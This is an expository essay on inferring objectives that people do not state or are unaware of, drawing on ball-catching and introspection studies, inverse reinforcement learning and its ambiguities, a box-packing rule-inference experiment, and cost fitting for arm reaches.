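# Unstated objectives in demonstrations: inferring aims that the human operator is not aware of

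## What it means to infer an objective nobody has stated

Inferring an unstated objective means working out what someone was trying to achieve from a record of them doing a task. Economists do this with purchases, movement scientists with walking and reaching, and engineers with the recordings they use to train robots. The record, called a demonstration, is a sequence of situations and the actions that a person, the demonstrator, took in them. The observer is whoever draws the inference, which may be a scientist or an algorithm. An objective is what the demonstrator's actions serve to achieve or avoid, with a weight on each part because most tasks involve conflicting aims, such as a driver's aims of arriving early and arriving safely.

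An observer can usually ask people what they are aiming for, but this does not work for catching a ball. In *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010) questioned 18 people aged 19 to 27, all of whom thought themselves above average at ball games. They asked them to imagine a ball coming at them from 20 metres away and explain how they would know whether to stand still, run forward or run back. Some credited experience but could not say what it had taught them. Others said they would judge by where the ball reached the top of its flight, staying put if that was halfway between them and the thrower and running in if it was nearer the thrower.

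The theory is wrong. Fielders set off in the right direction before the ball reaches its highest point. They could not see that point anyway, because the gaze of someone in the ball's path keeps rising smoothly as the ball passes through it. Air resistance also makes the flight lopsided, so the halfway rule would mislead even a fielder who could apply it. According to earlier experiments by Reed's co-authors and others, catchers seem to run at whatever speed keeps their angle of gaze rising, but more and more slowly. A fielder running in speeds up if the angle starts to drop, because the ball will fall short, and slows down if the rise starts to quicken, because the ball will go long. Only one of the 18 mentioned the angle, a physics graduate student who tried to work out the answer from first principles. He got the use of the angle wrong and said he had never thought of it before.

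### Unsaid, inarticulate, unaware

An objective can go unstated for different reasons. The demonstrator may be able to state it but hasn't, because nobody asked, it seemed too obvious, or they had some reason to keep quiet. They may sense the objective but be unable to put it into words, like a joiner who can feel that one joint is better than another but cannot say what makes it better. Or they may be unaware of the objective and would not recognise it if someone described it.

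Each kind of objective requires different evidence. The observer can learn an unsaid objective by asking, and the demonstration serves mainly to check that the answer is honest. The demonstrator can't state an inarticulate objective when asked, but can still choose between descriptions, or between two finished pieces of work. The observer can then check whether those choices are consistent and whether they agree with the behaviour. If the demonstrator is unaware of the objective, such choices don't reveal it either, and the observer has to show from the performance alone that the objective governs what the person does and that the person does not know it.

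Reed and colleagues tested three groups of people, giving each more help than the last. After the open question failed with the first group, they told the second about the angle of gaze and asked them to imagine how it changes during a catch. Most got it wrong. The third group caught balls and, immediately afterwards, tried to pick the description that best matched how their angle of gaze had changed. Many could not, and some confidently picked a pattern that would guarantee a miss. Those people had controlled the angle accurately while holding a false belief about it, which is a very clear case of unawareness.

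The psychologists Shanks and St. John argued that if a skill is stored in something like the connection strengths of a neural network, a person's failure to report it proves little, because nobody could report connection strengths. Reed and colleagues chose ball catching partly to meet this objection, since anyone can tell whether they are looking up or down. The objection is still a useful warning, because a demonstrator who cannot recite an equation may still be aware of what it describes.

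Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, coined the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but can't put into words. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. One of his examples was the cyclist, who unknowingly steers into each wobble along a curve that depends on the square of the speed. The American football player Walter Payton described something similar when he said of his moves, "I don't know why I did something. I just did it," as quoted in an essay on the philosophy site Minds Online.

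Polanyi was writing about knowledge, though, and extending his point to objectives takes a further step. A cyclist who cannot state the steering rule can still say that she wants to stay upright. Likewise, we can fairly describe the catcher's only objective as catching the ball and the angle of gaze as a means, and for many purposes that description is better. But people pursue means as they pursue ends, by acting to bring them about, and an observer who wants to predict how the fielder will run, or to build a machine that runs the same way, must take the angle into account. Most of the unstated objectives that observers have recovered are intermediate ones like this.

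### How far people misreport themselves

Polanyi's cyclist has no explanation to give, but Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the stronger claim that people who do explain their actions are often wrong. They argued that when people are right, it is because they hold a correct theory about people in general, which an onlooker could apply just as well. In their best-known experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was of the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when interviewers asked directly whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

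The main objection is that the shoppers may have been choosing on quality. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014), which credits the point to Smith and Miller (1978), observes that people tend to look at such a row one item at a time from left to right. Suppose a shopper prefers each new pair to the last as long as it is no worse. If the stockings are identical, she will choose the pair at the right-hand end, and she will describe her rule correctly when she says that she chose on quality. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's, where nobody would say that the day of the week had swayed the choice unconsciously. The four-to-one result could arise even if only some shoppers followed the rule some of the time.

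The objection matters as much as the experiment to anyone inferring objectives, because two explanations fit the same choices. The shoppers may like things on the right, or they may want quality, compare the items in order, and let the later item win a tie. If they started from the other end, they would still favor the right under the first explanation but would favor the left under the second.

If the shoppers did have a rule, it is puzzling that none of them reported it. The philosopher who raises this in a commentary on Newell and Shanks suggests that the set-up almost invited people to make something up, since the stockings were identical and there was no good reason to choose any of them. The philosopher also suggests that we shouldn't judge introspection by such a case, just as we wouldn't judge colour vision in low light. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that critics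 of introspection have taken its target to be the causes of a decision, when its proper target is the deciding itself. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves conceded that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

More recent evidence suggests that people know more about how they choose than earlier work implied. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, each listed with nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic. The participants then said how much weight they had put on each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the choices. The correlation within a person averaged 0.80 for homes, 0.86 in a repeat with new sets of choices, and 0.57 for films. Many participants had used a single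 attribute and so had little to remember, but excluding them lowered the figures only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Observers who saw all of a person's choices and were paid for accurate guesses did clearly worse than the person at estimating the weights. The team also invited 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average guess was 0.44.

People were less sure of how they had combined the weights. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with the one in six who would have been right by guessing. Morris and colleagues also found that the textbook weighted sum was the best description of only 40% of their participants. Earlier researchers had assumed it for everyone, which probably made people look more ignorant of themselves than they were.

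These findings don't show that the ball catchers were aware of what guided them. The homes came in tables with every attribute labelled, and Morris and colleagues think it plausible that influences are harder to notice when nobody has spelled them out. Awareness seems to vary a great deal with the task and also, in their data, from person to person. An observer therefore has to demonstrate that someone is unaware. Newell and Shanks say that in a proper test the question must concern what actually drives the behaviour, come during the task or straight after it, and give memory as much help as the task does, and the answer must not depend on what the person thinks the experimenter would like to hear. The recognition test just after a catch does well by these standards, but the question about the position of the stockings does not meet the first requirement.

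### The problem in reverse

Suppose that asking has failed and only the demonstration is left. The usual way to set out the problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each moment the world is in some state s, such as the positions of ball and fielder. The demonstrator takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A reward function R attaches a number to each state, higher for better. (Movement scientists tend to write a cost function, to be as small as possible, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.) The value V of a state is the total reward that a policy can expect from there on, with each further step counting for less by a discount factor γ between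 0 and 1:

V = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that maximises it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied the reverse problem of finding the reward functions for which a given policy would be optimal, given how actions change the world. This is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), though researchers who study movement more often call it inverse optimal control. Ng and Russell had two uses in mind for it, teaching a machine a skill by example and finding out what a natural system is optimising.

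Their answer for the simplest case is a list of inequalities. For every state s and every action a that the demonstrator could have taken instead of the chosen action π(s),

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

In words, the chosen action must lead to outcomes worth at least as much, on average, as those of any other action. The reward of the present state does not appear because it is the same for every action and so cancels, as Oh shows in the proof in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

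Real demonstrators slip, and a single slip breaks an inequality. Most observers therefore assume something looser, the noisy-rational model, on which people choose better actions more often without always choosing the best:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

Here the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and β measures how reliably the person acts on value. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they choose the best action nearly every time. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) applied the same idea to whole performances, so a performance's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises.

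Suppose a person picks A over B 73% of the time. With two options the formula becomes P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the value of A minus the value of B. A gap of 1 with β = 1 gives 0.73, as do a gap of 0.5 with β = 2 and a gap of 0.1 with β = 10. The same choices could therefore come from someone who moderately prefers A but chooses carelessly, or from someone who barely prefers A but chooses very carefully. A hundred observed choices would put β × gap somewhere between about 0.6 and 1.5, and a million would show that it is very close to 1, but no number of such choices would determine β and the gap separately. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability.

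The model still makes predictions that an observer can check. If the person also picks B over C 73% of the time, it predicts that they will pick A over C 88% of the time. But the formula cannot represent a mistake that always goes in the same direction. It treats errors as random variation around the best action, so a consistent error looks like a preference. This problem becomes acute with apprentices.

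### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

The trade between gap and β is the mildest of the ambiguities. *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of teaching slides from the Indian Institute of Science, includes a question for students, just after the optimality condition, about which obvious reward satisfies it. The answer is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. The noisy-rational model does rule out this particular solution, since a person who was indifferent between A and B would pick each half the time, not one of them 73% of the time.

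Rescaling is harder to get rid of. Multiplying every reward by seven leaves the best actions unchanged. Under the noisy-rational model, it would make the person choose those actions more consistently, but dividing β by seven cancels this effect exactly. In practice, observers fix a value for β. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) do this with the temperature, 1/β, in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and explain that changing it would change the scale of what they infer. Demonstrations therefore cannot establish that one surgeon cares twice as much about bleeding as another unless one assumes that the two are equally consistent. Ratios within one person, such as how much a surgeon cares about bleeding relative to time, are more reliable.

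The most troublesome ambiguity is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell worked out in 1999 for a different purpose: they wanted to give a learning machine helpful hints without altering what it would end up doing. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number, a potential, to each state, and add to the reward for each step from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole performance these additions telescope. The amount added on entering a state is subtracted on leaving it, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. This remainder is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change. The noisy-rational probabilities do not change either, because the values of all actions available in a given state shift by the same amount.

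Suppose a woman is walking to the shops, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 on a certain bridge and zero elsewhere. The shaped reward adds 9 when she steps onto the bridge and subtracts 10 when she steps off. If she steps off one step later, the subtraction is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9, so crossing gains her nothing. Staying on the bridge forever gains her nothing either, because each step there subtracts 1 and the discounted total of those subtractions is 9. She therefore behaves exactly as she would without the additions. But an observer who inferred this shaped reward would report that she loves arriving on the bridge and hates leaving it, and her walks would be consistent with that report.

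Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if one knows nothing about how actions change the world, only additions of this form are certain to leave the best policy unchanged.

Observers settle on a single reward partly by adding a tie-breaker, for instance choosing the reward that makes the demonstrated policy beat its rivals by the widest margin, and partly by restricting the candidates in advance to weighted sums of features that somebody thought relevant. Finn and colleagues mention a study of table tennis whose features included the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow. This works, but the tie-breaker and the features come from the observer and are not evidence about the demonstrator. The calculation also cannot produce an objective that nobody put on the list of features, which is a problem when the aim is to find objectives that nobody has thought of. Finn and colleagues let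 a neural network build the cost from raw measurements, so the observer doesn't have to list features. But this allows many more candidates, so they had to add a different kind of constraint.

The better remedy is more informative data. In the bridge example, suppose the walker becomes much less patient, so that γ falls to 0.5. The bonus of 9 for stepping onto the bridge now outweighs the later penalty, which has shrunk to 5, so the shaped reward predicts that she will go out of her way to cross bridges, while her real reward does not. Changing the environment can also distinguish the two rewards. If the shaped reward attaches the 9 to the step itself, and a flood has carried the bridge away, it predicts that she will keep taking that step from the bank, because she gets the bonus with no penalty afterwards. (If it attaches the 9 to arriving on the bridge, only the change in patience would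 distinguish them.) Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that, for noisy-rational choosers with a known β, behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to an added constant. An experimenter can seldom change how far ahead a person looks, so in practice the extra data usually has to come from a second environment.

People's own reports are another kind of extra data. In two experiments with homes by Morris and colleagues, the weights people stated carried 79% and 81% of the information in the weights fitted to their choices; with films it was 72%. Where people have that sort of access to their own weights, asking them would narrow the candidates a good deal, with much less effort than setting up a new environment. Asking doesn't help to identify an objective the demonstrator is unaware of.

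All of this assumes that the observer sees what the demonstrator saw. Benac and colleagues point out that when the same recorded situation leads to two different actions, no single policy based on the record can match both. The demonstrator may have been inconsistent or may have been responding to something unrecorded, and the observer cannot in general tell which from the record. Their method estimates how much unrecorded information would be needed to make the actions look optimal, but it does not recover that information.

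### As-if objectives and real ones

An observer who has narrowed the candidates to one has a function that would produce the behaviour if someone maximised it. This is an as-if objective, meaning that nothing in the demonstrator need correspond to it. Milton Friedman defended explanations of this kind in economics in 1953 with the example of an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls. Predictions made on that assumption are good, even though nobody supposes that he does the calculations.

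An as-if objective is enough to predict the next shot on the same table. But an observer who wants to use the objective elsewhere, whether to teach it, build it into a robot, or tell a surgeon what she has been caring about, needs to know whether something in the person registers the quantity and adjusts the actions to suit it. This need not be conscious. The catcher's eyes supply the angle and the legs respond to it, so the angle qualifies. A cook who salts the water at a certain moment because her teacher always did may fit her teacher's objective perfectly without having that objective herself.

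Newell and Shanks describe how easily a rule that fits people's behavior can be mistaken for a rule they use. In a long line of experiments, people study strings of letters that follow a hidden grammar and can afterwards tell new grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones, without being able to state the rules. Although the grammar fits their judgments, they probably don't use it, even unconsciously. In many of these experiments, the idea that people remember whole strings and judge new ones by resemblance explains their performance at least as well.

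Fielders' behaviour does help distinguish between rival objectives. "Get to the landing place as soon as possible" and "keep the gaze rising at a decreasing rate" both end in a catch. However, a fast runner trying to get there soonest should arrive early and wait, while one who controls the angle should arrive together with the ball. Films show fielders arriving with the ball, but some baseball spectators have reported players standing and waiting for it. Defenders of the angle theory reply that a fielder who is already at the right depth and only has to move sideways can get there early. That seems reasonable, though they offered this explanation after the conflicting reports.

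An intervention test changes the situation so that rival objectives predict different behaviour, then checks which prediction holds. Starting the shoppers from the right would be an example, and experiments on walking have taken the method furthest. The test rules out only the rivals that predicted something else, so a function that survives may still be as-if, failing to predict behaviour under some change nobody has tried. A negative result, in which the person carries on as before, is ambiguous. The person may never have had the objective, or may have it but not yet have discovered that a different action now serves it better. To tell these apart, the observer has to give the demonstrator time and some reason to explore.

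## People packing boxes by rules they do not write down

An observer who infers someone's objective usually has no known objective to check the result against. To create one, Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025), in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, wrote 12 rules for packing a box. They showed people arrangements that obeyed all 12 and asked them to pack boxes in the same way. They could then check how many of the rules an algorithm recovered from the packing, and how many the packers could write down.

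The practical aim was to let a worker retrain a robot by packing a few boxes. In *Inference and Task Planning over Spatially Complex Problems*, Cuellar (2022) had worked on an earlier version of the method, which was meant to let a robot take on a new task without anyone changing its code.

The objectives here are rules that either hold or fail, whereas a reward function gives each aim a weight. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, show why someone might prefer rules. They fitted a reward to demonstrations in which an agent on a grid reached a charging tile without touching lava. The reward led to a safe route in the original layout, but when they removed one charging tile, the highest-scoring route ran through the lava. A rule against touching lava would exclude that route no matter how much closer it brought the agent to a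 charging tile.

### The packing task

The 35 participants, aged 18 to 34, worked on a screen that showed a table, the four walls of an open box, and two to four objects of each color (red, green and blue). They first made five arrangements without any instructions. Then everyone saw the same eight samples and made eight arrangements meant to follow every spatial pattern they had noticed. Next they described the patterns in their own words. After that, the researchers taught them a formal language and asked them to write the patterns in it.

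The language has two basic relations. An object can lie entirely to one side of another (north, south, east or west, as on a map), or touch it on one side. Both relations can apply to whole colours. "Green is east of blue" means every green object is east of every blue one, while a touching rule requires each object of one colour to touch at least one of the other. "And", "or" and "not" combine these into longer rules.

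The 12 rules come in four groups of three:

- Blue is north of red, green is east of red, and green is east of blue.
- Every object touches another of its own colour, with one rule for each colour.
- Every object sits in a corner formed by its neighbours or the walls. A blue object, for example, must touch blue or a wall on its west side, and blue, red or a wall to the north or south.
- Every object is inside the box, again with one rule for each colour.

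A box packed this way has blue against the left-hand wall, red below it, and green against the right-hand wall.

### From boxes to rules

The algorithm first checks every "or" rule up to a certain length, with some restrictions to keep the list manageable, and discards any rule that at least one of the person's eight arrangements breaks. It skips longer rules that a surviving shorter rule already implies.

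Some of the surviving rules will have held by luck. To find them, the algorithm takes arrangements the person made, scatters the objects at random over the table, and repeats this until it has 100 random arrangements. It then counts what share p of the objects obey the rule anyway. If the person placed n objects of the relevant colour, the probability that all of them obeyed the rule by luck is

pⁿ

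and the algorithm keeps the rule if this is below 0.05.

With two to four objects of each colour in each of eight arrangements, n is typically about 24. The algorithm keeps a rule that a random object meets half the time, because 0.5²⁴ is about 0.00000006, and drops one that a random object meets 95% of the time, because 0.95²⁴ is about 0.29. The cutoff is about 88%, so the filter removes only rules that nearly any placement would satisfy. Objects scattered at random almost never touch exactly, so rules about touching easily pass the filter.

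Multiplying the probabilities assumes that each object obeys or breaks the rule independently of the others, which isn't true here. If two blue objects touch, both satisfy the rule about touching blue. Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be unrealistic but defend it because it makes the calculation tractable. In the extreme case, where all the objects of one colour in a box obey or break a rule together, there are only eight independent trials, and the dividing line falls from 88% to 69%.

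The comparison with random behaviour comes from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. If q is the demonstrator's success rate on a rule, p is the rate for random actions, and N is the number of demonstrations, they score the rule by

N × [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

For a rule that every demonstration obeys, q is 1 and the score reduces to −ln(pᴺ), so a smaller probability of luck means a higher score. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues pick the single specification with the highest score and tolerate occasional slips. The box-packing algorithm keeps every rule whose probability of luck is below the cut-off, but a single misplaced object eliminates a rule.

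### What people packed and what they wrote

The algorithm recovered each of the 12 rules from the packing of at least 74% of the participants. The participants themselves stated far fewer rules, especially in the formal language.

| Rules | Recovered from packing | In plain language | In the formal language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the colours | 100% | 94% | 80–86% |
| Touching own colour | 100% | 83% | 20% |
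| Sitting in a corner | 88–91% | 63% | 6–9% |
| Inside the box | 74–88% | 3% | 0–3% |

A computer then generated two new arrangements for each person, one from the rules inferred from their packing and one from the rules they had written in the formal language. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each arrangement matched the patterns in their own boxes. Ratings were reliably above the midpoint for the inferred rules (p = 0.00000005) and below it for the written rules (p = 0.0000004). Cuellar and colleagues also asked which arrangement matched better, but do not report the answers.

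They also tested whether the packing yielded more of the 12 rules than the formal statements did, and got p = 0.0005. This is the smallest value their test can produce with 12 pairs, and it means that the packing did better on every rule. But the 12 rules are four kinds of rule repeated for three colours, and with four pairs the same test could not produce a p-value below 0.125. The difference is large enough to see without a test, but it is harder to interpret.

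### Unwritten rules and unknown rules

Cuellar and colleagues conclude that demonstrations capture what people intend better than direct specification does. This is convincing in practice for the formal language, because a robot that followed what the participants wrote would have packed boxes that did not look like their own.

People's failure to write a rule formally is little evidence about whether they knew it. Of the participants, 83% described the touching rules in plain language and 20% could write them formally, so at least 63% knew a rule that they could not put into the formal language, which they had only just learned. To state that blue touches blue on some side, they had to join four separate relations with "or".

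Even people with more preparation find such languages hard. In *STL*, named after signal temporal logic, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of formal rules would guarantee victory in a simple game of capture the flag. Participants chose the right answer out of three 45% of the time on average. Presenting the rules as English text made no significant difference, so part of the difficulty is probably working out what several rules imply together.

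The plain-language column is better evidence, and its most striking figure is the 3%, or one person in 35, for keeping things inside the box. However, the last three rules follow from the others, as the full list of 12 in Cuellar and colleagues' appendix shows.

The rules for each colour together imply that every object is inside the box. Each blue or red object must touch a wall or its own colour on its west side, so every row of blue or red has a wall at its west end. Every row of green likewise has a wall at its east end. Blue and red must also be west of green. If any green objects were outside the box, the only wall to their east would be the outer face of the left-hand wall. Blue and red would then be further left, with no wall to their west, so green must be inside. The only wall that can be at the west end of the blue and red rows is therefore the inner face of the left-hand wall,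 which puts them inside too.

Anyone who follows the other rules will therefore put everything in the box without a separate rule. Similarly, a person who writes that the blue objects go in the upper left corner, the example description in the slides by Cuellar and colleagues, has implied that they go in the box. The rest may have thought it too obvious to mention. If so, they knew the rule and could have stated it, but didn't.

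The corner rules are a more promising case, because about 90% of participants obeyed them but only 63% described them. Cuellar and colleagues admit that matching descriptions to formal rules is partly subjective. Some people may have cared about corners without being able to say so. The rules could also describe someone's boxes accurately without having been her aim. Participants were copying samples, so a person who noticed neat blocks of colour and built her own would satisfy the corner rules without having thought about corners.

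The algorithm could not have proposed that aim, because the language cannot describe the shape of a group. Cuellar and colleagues loosened the restrictions on which rules the algorithm considered, increasing the number it checked from about 49,000 to 470,000 per person, and it inferred exactly the same rules. This suggests the restrictions had not distorted the results, but all 470,000 rules were still about touching and compass directions.

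### "Not by chance" and "intended"

In their slides, Cuellar and colleagues describe the second step of the algorithm as finding the probability that a rule is "incidentally satisfied". A rule can be incidentally satisfied by luck or as a side effect of another aim, and comparing the packing with randomly scattered objects tests only for luck. If the packer wants neat blocks, her objects will sit in corners far more often than scattered objects do, so the algorithm will keep the corner rules with great confidence.

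Showing that a pattern did not arise by chance therefore does not show that the person intended it. *From Demonstrations to Task-Space Specifications* (2020), which is about teaching robots things like how far to stay from fragile objects, more modestly calls learned specifications "the observed regularities in the human behavior".

Whether a pattern counts as chance also depends on the arrangements it is compared with. For 15 of the participants, Cuellar and colleagues replaced the random arrangements with ones that the other 20 had made before seeing any samples. If people put objects in the box without being asked, "inside the box" is not unusual in this comparison and the algorithm may drop it, even though habits that everybody shares are among the objectives most likely to go unstated. The two groups gave similar ratings (p = 0.87), which Cuellar and colleagues take as a sign that random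 placement is a good enough substitute for human placement. Even with larger groups, this would not be a strong test, because it compares the ratings and not the inferred rules.

The algorithm also does not correct for the number of rules it checks. It checked about 49,000 rules against each person's boxes and applied the same 0.05 cut-off to every rule that held in all of them. A standard correction divides the cut-off by the number of rules checked, which lowers it to about one in a million. With 24 objects, a rule would then pass only if no more than 56% of random objects met it, instead of 88%. The rule that half of random objects meet would still pass, as would the touching rules, but a rule that 80% meet would not.

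A bigger gap is that the table counts how many of the 12 rules were recovered, but not how many other rules were inferred with them. The ratings don't fill this gap. Every inferred rule holds in all of a person's boxes, so an arrangement that also obeys the rules that hold only by coincidence will look more like that person's work.

The difference between a preference and a requirement matters when a robot can't follow every rule. The slides give "apples are to the left of cans" as an example of a preference and securing fruit against the box walls as an example of a requirement. A packer who always does both gives equally consistent evidence for each, so consistency doesn't show which rule the robot should drop when a box is too full for both.

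### What a follow-up interview would add

An interviewer could first ask each packer what mattered, then show her pairs of finished boxes that differ in a single rule. Judging a box should be easier than describing what makes one good. Shah, Kamath and colleagues note in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* that apprentices can tell whether someone has done a task correctly long before they are expert at it.

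The packer might be shown a box with the blue objects loose in the middle, which breaks the rule that they go in a corner but keeps them inside. If she rejects it and explains that they belong in a corner, she knew the rule and had not stated it. If she consistently rejects such boxes but cannot explain why, she may have an objective she can't put into words. If she doesn't object, the corners were probably a by-product, although she could still be following the rule without knowing it.

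The interviewer should avoid reading out the inferred rules and asking whether she meant them. Participants in the capture-the-flag study by Siu and colleagues tended to accept the rules they were shown, so they did much worse on the faulty sets of rules. Mixing in some rules she had broken when packing would show how readily she agrees to rules she didn't follow.

To help resolve whatever the interview leaves open, the researchers could have her pack more boxes, using objects of awkward sizes that cannot form a neat block. Still fitting each one into a corner would be evidence for the corner rule, while leaving corners empty to keep the group compact would be evidence for the block rule.

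## Walking and reaching at costs nobody can report

People who pack a box can usually describe at least some of the rules they followed, but few walkers could say why they take about 108 steps a minute and not 100, and few people reaching for a door frame could say why they touched it at that height. Yet these movements are very regular. *The Inactivation Principle* (2008) reviews experiments in which a pointing finger follows a nearly straight path and its speed rises and falls in a bell-shaped curve, even when the distance, speed or load changes.

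Movement scientists often explain such regularities by supposing that the nervous system minimizes some cost. If they are right, that cost is a good candidate for an objective that people do not know they have.

### Fitting a cost to a movement

Researchers have proposed many costs. One is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which is low when a movement is smooth. Others are the energy spent at the joints, the strength of the nerve signals to the muscles (effort), and the distance by which the hand misses its target. Researchers usually picked one cost, calculated the movement that would minimise it, and compared that movement with a recording. But several costs fit the same recordings. For example, minimising jerk and minimising changes in torque (the turning force at each joint) both predict that a hand moving between two points on a horizontal surface will follow a nearly straight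 path.

Inverse optimal control starts from the recording instead. The engineer Rudolf Kalman raised a version of the problem in 1964, when he asked which cost a given control system minimises. The observer writes the total cost as a weighted sum of the candidates,

C = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ

and a computer searches for the weights. For each set of weights, it calculates the movement that minimises C and measures how far this lies from the recorded movement. It then adjusts the weights and repeats the calculation until the gap stops shrinking.

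Suppose a woman reaches for a vertical pole, and all that matters is the height h, in centimetres, at which she touches it. From her starting posture, the energy cost is h², which is lowest at 0, and the smoothness cost is (h − 10)², which is lowest at 10. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so the observer can set the weight on energy to 1 and look for the weight on smoothness, w. The total

h² + w(h − 10)²

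is lowest at h = 10w / (1 + w). If she touches the pole at 4 cm, w must be 2/3.

A cost with a smaller weight can still make up more of the total. At 4 cm, energy contributes 16 and smoothness contributes 2/3 × 36 = 24, so smoothness accounts for 60% of the total.

Some value of w would also have matched any other height between 0 and 10 cm, so the fit does not test whether energy and smoothness are the right costs. To test that, the observer has to have her reach from a different posture. If the energy cost is now lowest at 20 cm and the smoothness cost at 0, a weight of 2/3 predicts that she will touch the pole at 12 cm. If she touches it at 17 cm, either her weights depend on her posture or the list of costs is wrong.

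### Reaching for a bar

Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, ran an experiment much like this with 20 people. Each participant sat facing a vertical bar 2.5 metres tall, closed their eyes, and quickly touched it with a fingertip. Nobody told them how high to touch it. Each person made 20 reaches from each of five starting arm postures, for a total of 2,000 reaches. The bar made it easier to distinguish the candidate costs, because costs that predict similar paths to a single point can predict quite different heights on a bar.

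Most participants kept reaching to the same region of the bar from a given posture, although any point within reach was allowed. Berret and colleagues fitted a weighted combination of eight candidate costs, using one set of weights for each person across all five postures. The costs were jerk of the hand, jerk and acceleration of the joint angles, torque, change in torque, mechanical energy, effort, and a measure that favours short paths through the possible positions of the arm.

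For 15 of the 20 participants, the best total consisted almost entirely of two costs:

energy = ∫ (|τ₁ω₁| + |τ₂ω₂|) dt

roughness = ∫ (α₁² + α₂²) dt

Here 1 and 2 stand for the shoulder and the elbow, τ is the torque at the joint, ω is how fast the joint turns, and α is how quickly that speed changes. Across all participants, energy made up about 40% of the total cost and roughness at the joints about 35%, while effort and change in torque contributed almost nothing.

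From two of the postures, minimising roughness alone predicted a path that curved the wrong way, while minimising energy alone predicted one that curved the right way but too much. Berret and colleagues combined energy and joint acceleration, weighted ten to one for everyone, and this mixture predicted the curve well. Its prediction of the height at which people touched the bar was off by about 8 cm, which was worse than joint smoothness alone (about 5 cm) but better than energy alone (11 cm) or effort (23 cm).

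The best mixture can never fit worse than the best of its component costs, because the algorithm can set any weight to zero. It will usually fit slightly better, even if the additional costs play no part in the movement. *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* reports a case where this may have happened. Its mixture missed the recorded positions by 5.5 cm on average, compared with 15.5 cm for energy alone and 6.2 cm for a purely kinematic cost, which depends on the arm's motion and not on the forces. The difference between the mixture and the kinematic cost was not statistically significant. Berret and colleagues make a better case for a mixture, because they held the ratio fixed and their mixture captured a curve that neither cost could capture alone. But it would be rash to conclude that all reaching minimises energy and roughness in some proportion.

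### When caution looks like thrift

Berret and colleagues fitted the average reach, as if people planned a movement and then carried it out exactly. Real movements vary between attempts, and they vary more when the command to the muscles is stronger. Someone who cares only about hitting the target therefore has a reason to move gently. An observer who ignores this variation may conclude that the person is trying to save effort.

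Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, included this kind of noise in the inference, along with the person's own uncertainty. She senses the position and speed of her hand only roughly, and less accurately when they are large, so she acts on an estimate. The observer can record the hand's movement but not the estimate. For a given set of costs, the method therefore calculates a probability distribution over her estimate at each moment, and uses it to calculate the probability of her next recorded position. It selects the costs that make the whole recording most probable.

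Schultheis and colleagues tested the method on simulated reaches with three known costs, which penalized effort during the movement and any speed or acceleration left at the end. The typical error in the recovered costs, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.027. It rose to 1.766 when they left the command-dependent noise out of the inference, and to 0.702, about 26 times the error of the full method, when they replaced that noise with constant noise of the right average size.

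These figures apply to a simulated person who behaves exactly as the model assumes. The only real movements in the paper are reaches by a macaque monkey. Reaches simulated with the fitted costs looked very like the monkey's, but nobody knows the monkey's true costs, so this doesn't show that the method recovered them. Schultheis and colleagues also supplied the mechanics of the arm and the amount of noise, and inferred only the costs. They argue that researchers often know both quite well. But if the assumed noise were wrong for a particular person, the error would probably distort the inferred costs, as it did in the simulations.

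### Every movement is optimal for some cost

A more basic objection to all these methods is that any movement minimises some cost, such as one that is 0 for that movement and 1 for every other. Restricting the candidates to costs with a physical meaning helps, but an observer who can combine eight of them, and change the combination from task to task, can still explain almost anything. Berret and colleagues concede that such a theory "could be unfalsifiable".

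One of Berret and colleagues' participants touched the bar in many different places, and another became much more erratic halfway through the session. The algorithm still found a cost for each of them, with no weight on energy. Berret and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can detect people who optimise something different, but the two may have just been bored or curious. Their fits were poor, with average errors of 6.1 and 6.2 cm, but one participant who behaved normally had an error of 6.5 cm, so a poor fit would not have been enough to identify them.

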